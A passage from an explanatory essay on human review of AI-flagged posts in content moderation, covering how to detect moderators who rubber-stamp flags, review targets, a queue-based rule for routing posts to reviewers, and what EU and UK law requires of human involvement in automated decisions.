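| First moderator | First confirms, second clears | First clears, second confirms | Disagreements |
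|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful | 59 | 59 | 118 |
| Confirms everything | 125 | 0 | 125 |

An employer who counted only how often two reviewers disagree could see almost no difference between two careful reviewers and a pair in which one confirms every flag. The direction of the disagreements shows which pair is which. Two careful reviewers will each sometimes clear a post that the other would remove, while a reviewer who confirms every flag never does.

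The table assumes that the two moderators' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they had the same training. Two moderators who know they share a sample could also coordinate their answers. The method doubles the cost of reviewing each post in the sample and exposes a second person to its content.

Appeals draw on what users know about their own posts. A platform could use them to compare moderators who share a queue, although they are a poor measure for outsiders, as YouTube's reinstatement figures showed. If 90% of the 1,500 flags in a shift are correct, a moderator who confirms them all removes 150 harmless posts, while the careful reviewer removes 30. If one in ten of those users appeals and 80% of the appeals succeed, the first moderator has 12 decisions reversed and the second has two or three.

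Comparing how often two moderators' decisions are reversed on appeal is misleading if the people whose posts they review appeal at different rates. A moderator could also keep reversals low by clearing posts from popular accounts, whose owners complain, and confirming flags on everyone else. Platforms can reduce reversals even more easily by making appeals difficult. TSPA warns that a low reversal rate may mean that most decisions were right or that users have given up on appealing.

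### Targets that fit the item

Catching moderators who confirm flags without reading the posts does little good if their targets leave them no time to read. A daily target lets a moderator save time on spam and spend it on posts that make an argument, but only if she gets enough spam. On the day of a large demonstration, her queue may fill with posts showing placards, and the same target becomes much harder to meet.

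A target could instead weight each item by the time its kind usually takes. If a piece of spam takes ten seconds and a quotation takes 90, the quotation would count as nine pieces of spam. Whoever sorts the items would then decide how much time each one gets. Software that mistook the placard for a plain slur would allot it ten seconds, so moderators need a way to mark an item as hard. Some moderators would mark everything as hard, so the platform would have to check a sample of those claims.

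Chatterjee and colleagues' proposal to give every action the same number of steps also needs careful design. A platform could satisfy it by asking the moderator for a reason whether she confirms the flag or clears the content. But if the screen fills in the software's reason in advance, confirming is still quicker. To avoid this, she would have to choose the rule herself when she confirms, and the exception that applies or the element of the rule that is missing when she clears. Even then, a moderator in a hurry might always choose the first reason on the list.

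### The cost of slower review

Supporters of tight targets can reply that slower review leaves harmful posts up for longer. Ten moderators who each decide 1,500 items a shift get through 15,000 a day. If they took 25 seconds per item instead of 19, they would decide about 11,500. If the platform kept sending 15,000 a day, about 17,400 posts would be waiting after five days, which is a day and a half's work at the slower pace.

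Who the delay harms depends on whether the posts stay up during it. Ofcom explains that leaving suspected violations up until a person has seen them means fewer wrongful removals, but more people see the real violations. If the platform takes the posts down first, the woman with the placard waits a day and a half to get hers back. Ofcom also notes that hiring more moderators may bring diminishing returns, because the extra staff would deal with comparatively less harmful content.

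The second part of the reply is that slower review makes moderators look at disturbing material for longer. A moderator's shift stays the same length, so she would see fewer items and spend more time on each. If the platform hired extra staff to keep up, more people would see the material. But a moderator rarely needs extra seconds to recognise a beheading, and longer time limits for quotations and arguments would leave her exposure to violent videos about the same. Careful review and limiting exposure conflict more in cases of suspected child abuse, where a moderator may need to look longer to tell a medical photograph from a crime.

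### When another review isn't worth the wait

Sending fewer items to people is a way to give each one more time without a backlog. Lykouris and Weng turn their idea of weighing error against delay into a formula for choosing them. Let r be the expected harm per minute of relying on the software's best guess about a post, ℓ the number of minutes for which people go on viewing the post, and Q the number of similar posts already waiting. The platform sends the post to a person if

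β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The left side is the harm that an immediate review would prevent, multiplied by a weight, β. Q stands for the delay, since each extra post delays more of the others when the queue is longer. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(K × ℓ), where K is the number of kinds of post and ℓ is the longest viewing time among them.

Suppose people view two kinds of post for 10,000 minutes (about a week) each, and every mistake does one unit of harm per minute. Half the posts of the first kind break the rules, so the software's guess is wrong half the time and r is 0.5. The rule sends another of these posts to review if 35 or fewer are waiting. Among posts of the second kind, 95% break the rules. The software removes them all, so it is wrong only 5% of the time and r is 0.05. The rule sends another of these posts to review only if three or fewer are waiting. When the queue is busy, most of the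 near-certain flags are therefore not sent to review.

In an example from Lykouris and Weng, a platform has one reviewer, and posts arrive twice as fast as she can decide them. Sending her no posts fails because nobody corrects the software. Sending her every post also fails, because the queue grows until posts wait longer than anyone goes on viewing them, and by then her decision makes no difference. In a simulation where the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two, their rule, which accounts for the length of the queue, came close to the best achievable result, while five rules that ignored it did much worse. The simulation didn't include real moderators or posts.

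Lykouris and Weng leave open how to account for reviewers who make mistakes. A rough adjustment is to multiply the left side of their rule by the net share of mistakes that review removes. The careful reviewer would cut mistakes on the first kind of post by 75%, which lowers the limit from 35 waiting posts to 26. On the second kind, she would make slightly more mistakes than the software, 57.5 per 1,000 posts against 50, so the platform shouldn't send her any of those. The adjusted rule would never justify a delay for a moderator who confirms every decision, because she corrects no mistakes.

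Sending people too few posts also causes a problem, because the software learns from their decisions. In another of Lykouris and Weng's examples, text posts keep the queue full and reviewers never get to the videos. The software has no decisions about videos to learn from, so it leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving a place in the queue for one post at a time whose label would help the software learn. A platform that stopped sending near-certain flags to people could likewise keep sending a small random sample of those flags.

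### What European law requires

Moderators in India had roughly 19 seconds for each item. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether confirming a flag that quickly counts as human review. The main laws don't set a minimum time, so any answer has to come from their wording.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act applies only to complaints, so a platform can't break it by rushing the first decision. The text, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this lets staff supervise the system without examining every complaint. If so, a person who rejects an appeal after 19 seconds has done more than the law requires. On a stricter reading, a decision is still based solely on automated means if the person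 merely approves the software's output.

The Digital Services Act's reporting duties wouldn't show whether moderators review flagged content or approve the flags automatically. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, Article 42 requires very large platforms to report at least every six months on the staff they assign to moderation in each EU language. Article 15 also requires reporting on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Neither article requires platforms to report how long moderators spend on an item or how many false flags they confirm.

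Data protection law addresses this question more directly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) notes in its guidelines that searching for illegal content may involve processing personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to moderation too. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to this article, though that case did not involve moderators.

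In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender relies heavily on that score when deciding whether to offer the person a contract. By analogy, an AI flag might be the real decision if moderators nearly always follow it.

The analogy is uncertain because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while a platform usually runs both the software and the review. A high confirmation rate also doesn't prove heavy reliance on the software. If Article 22 does apply, f would be better evidence than review time. A moderator who spends 19 seconds on each post but clears most false flags is plainly judging the posts, unlike one who confirms 95% of the false flags.

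The removal must also have a significant effect. Losing one photograph of a placard probably doesn't, but losing an account, as Mark did, may.

### What British law requires

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with the rules on automated decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may generally take such decisions, even ones with significant effects, if they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, including political opinions, which a photograph from a demonstration may well reveal.

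The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, though a minister can make regulations about what counts. For the intelligence services, the test is only whether a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A 19-second confirmation would easily meet that test, but meaningful involvement presumably requires more.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what real review requires. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. She should do this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, and the company should keep a record of her involvement.

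Nineteen seconds could be enough to review a short insult, but not a comment whose meaning depends on a conversation the moderator can't see, because she hasn't considered the relevant facts. The woman in India whose supervisor told her to leave no yellow words on a profile would not be doing real review however much time she had, since she had no discretion. A quality score that penalizes moderators for overruling the software would also be a problem. In 2019, according to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not suffer for overruling the software.

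ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* treats the removal of content that scores above a confidence threshold as solely automated, but not the blocking of exact copies of material that people have already judged. Its example of a significant effect is a video creator who loses income when software removes a video. The guidance still refers to the old Article 22, and it doesn't discuss moderators who confirm flags without reading the posts.

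The newer guidance isn't final either. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the final text and 2027 as the earliest date for a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

The regulator already doubts that companies apply the idea consistently. After speaking to 30 employers about recruitment software, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, some without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A platform might make the same mistake about a review queue in which people press the button but the software in effect decides.

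Under Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content, issued under the Online Safety Act, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set targets for both the speed and the accuracy of moderation, and balance the need to act swiftly against the importance of getting decisions right. The codes don't set a minimum review time or level of accuracy. A platform could therefore keep a 19-second average if it also set an accuracy target and could explain how it balanced the two. It could also measure accuracy with a quality score, but if more than 95% of the flags are right, a moderator can meet that score by approving every flag without opening a post.
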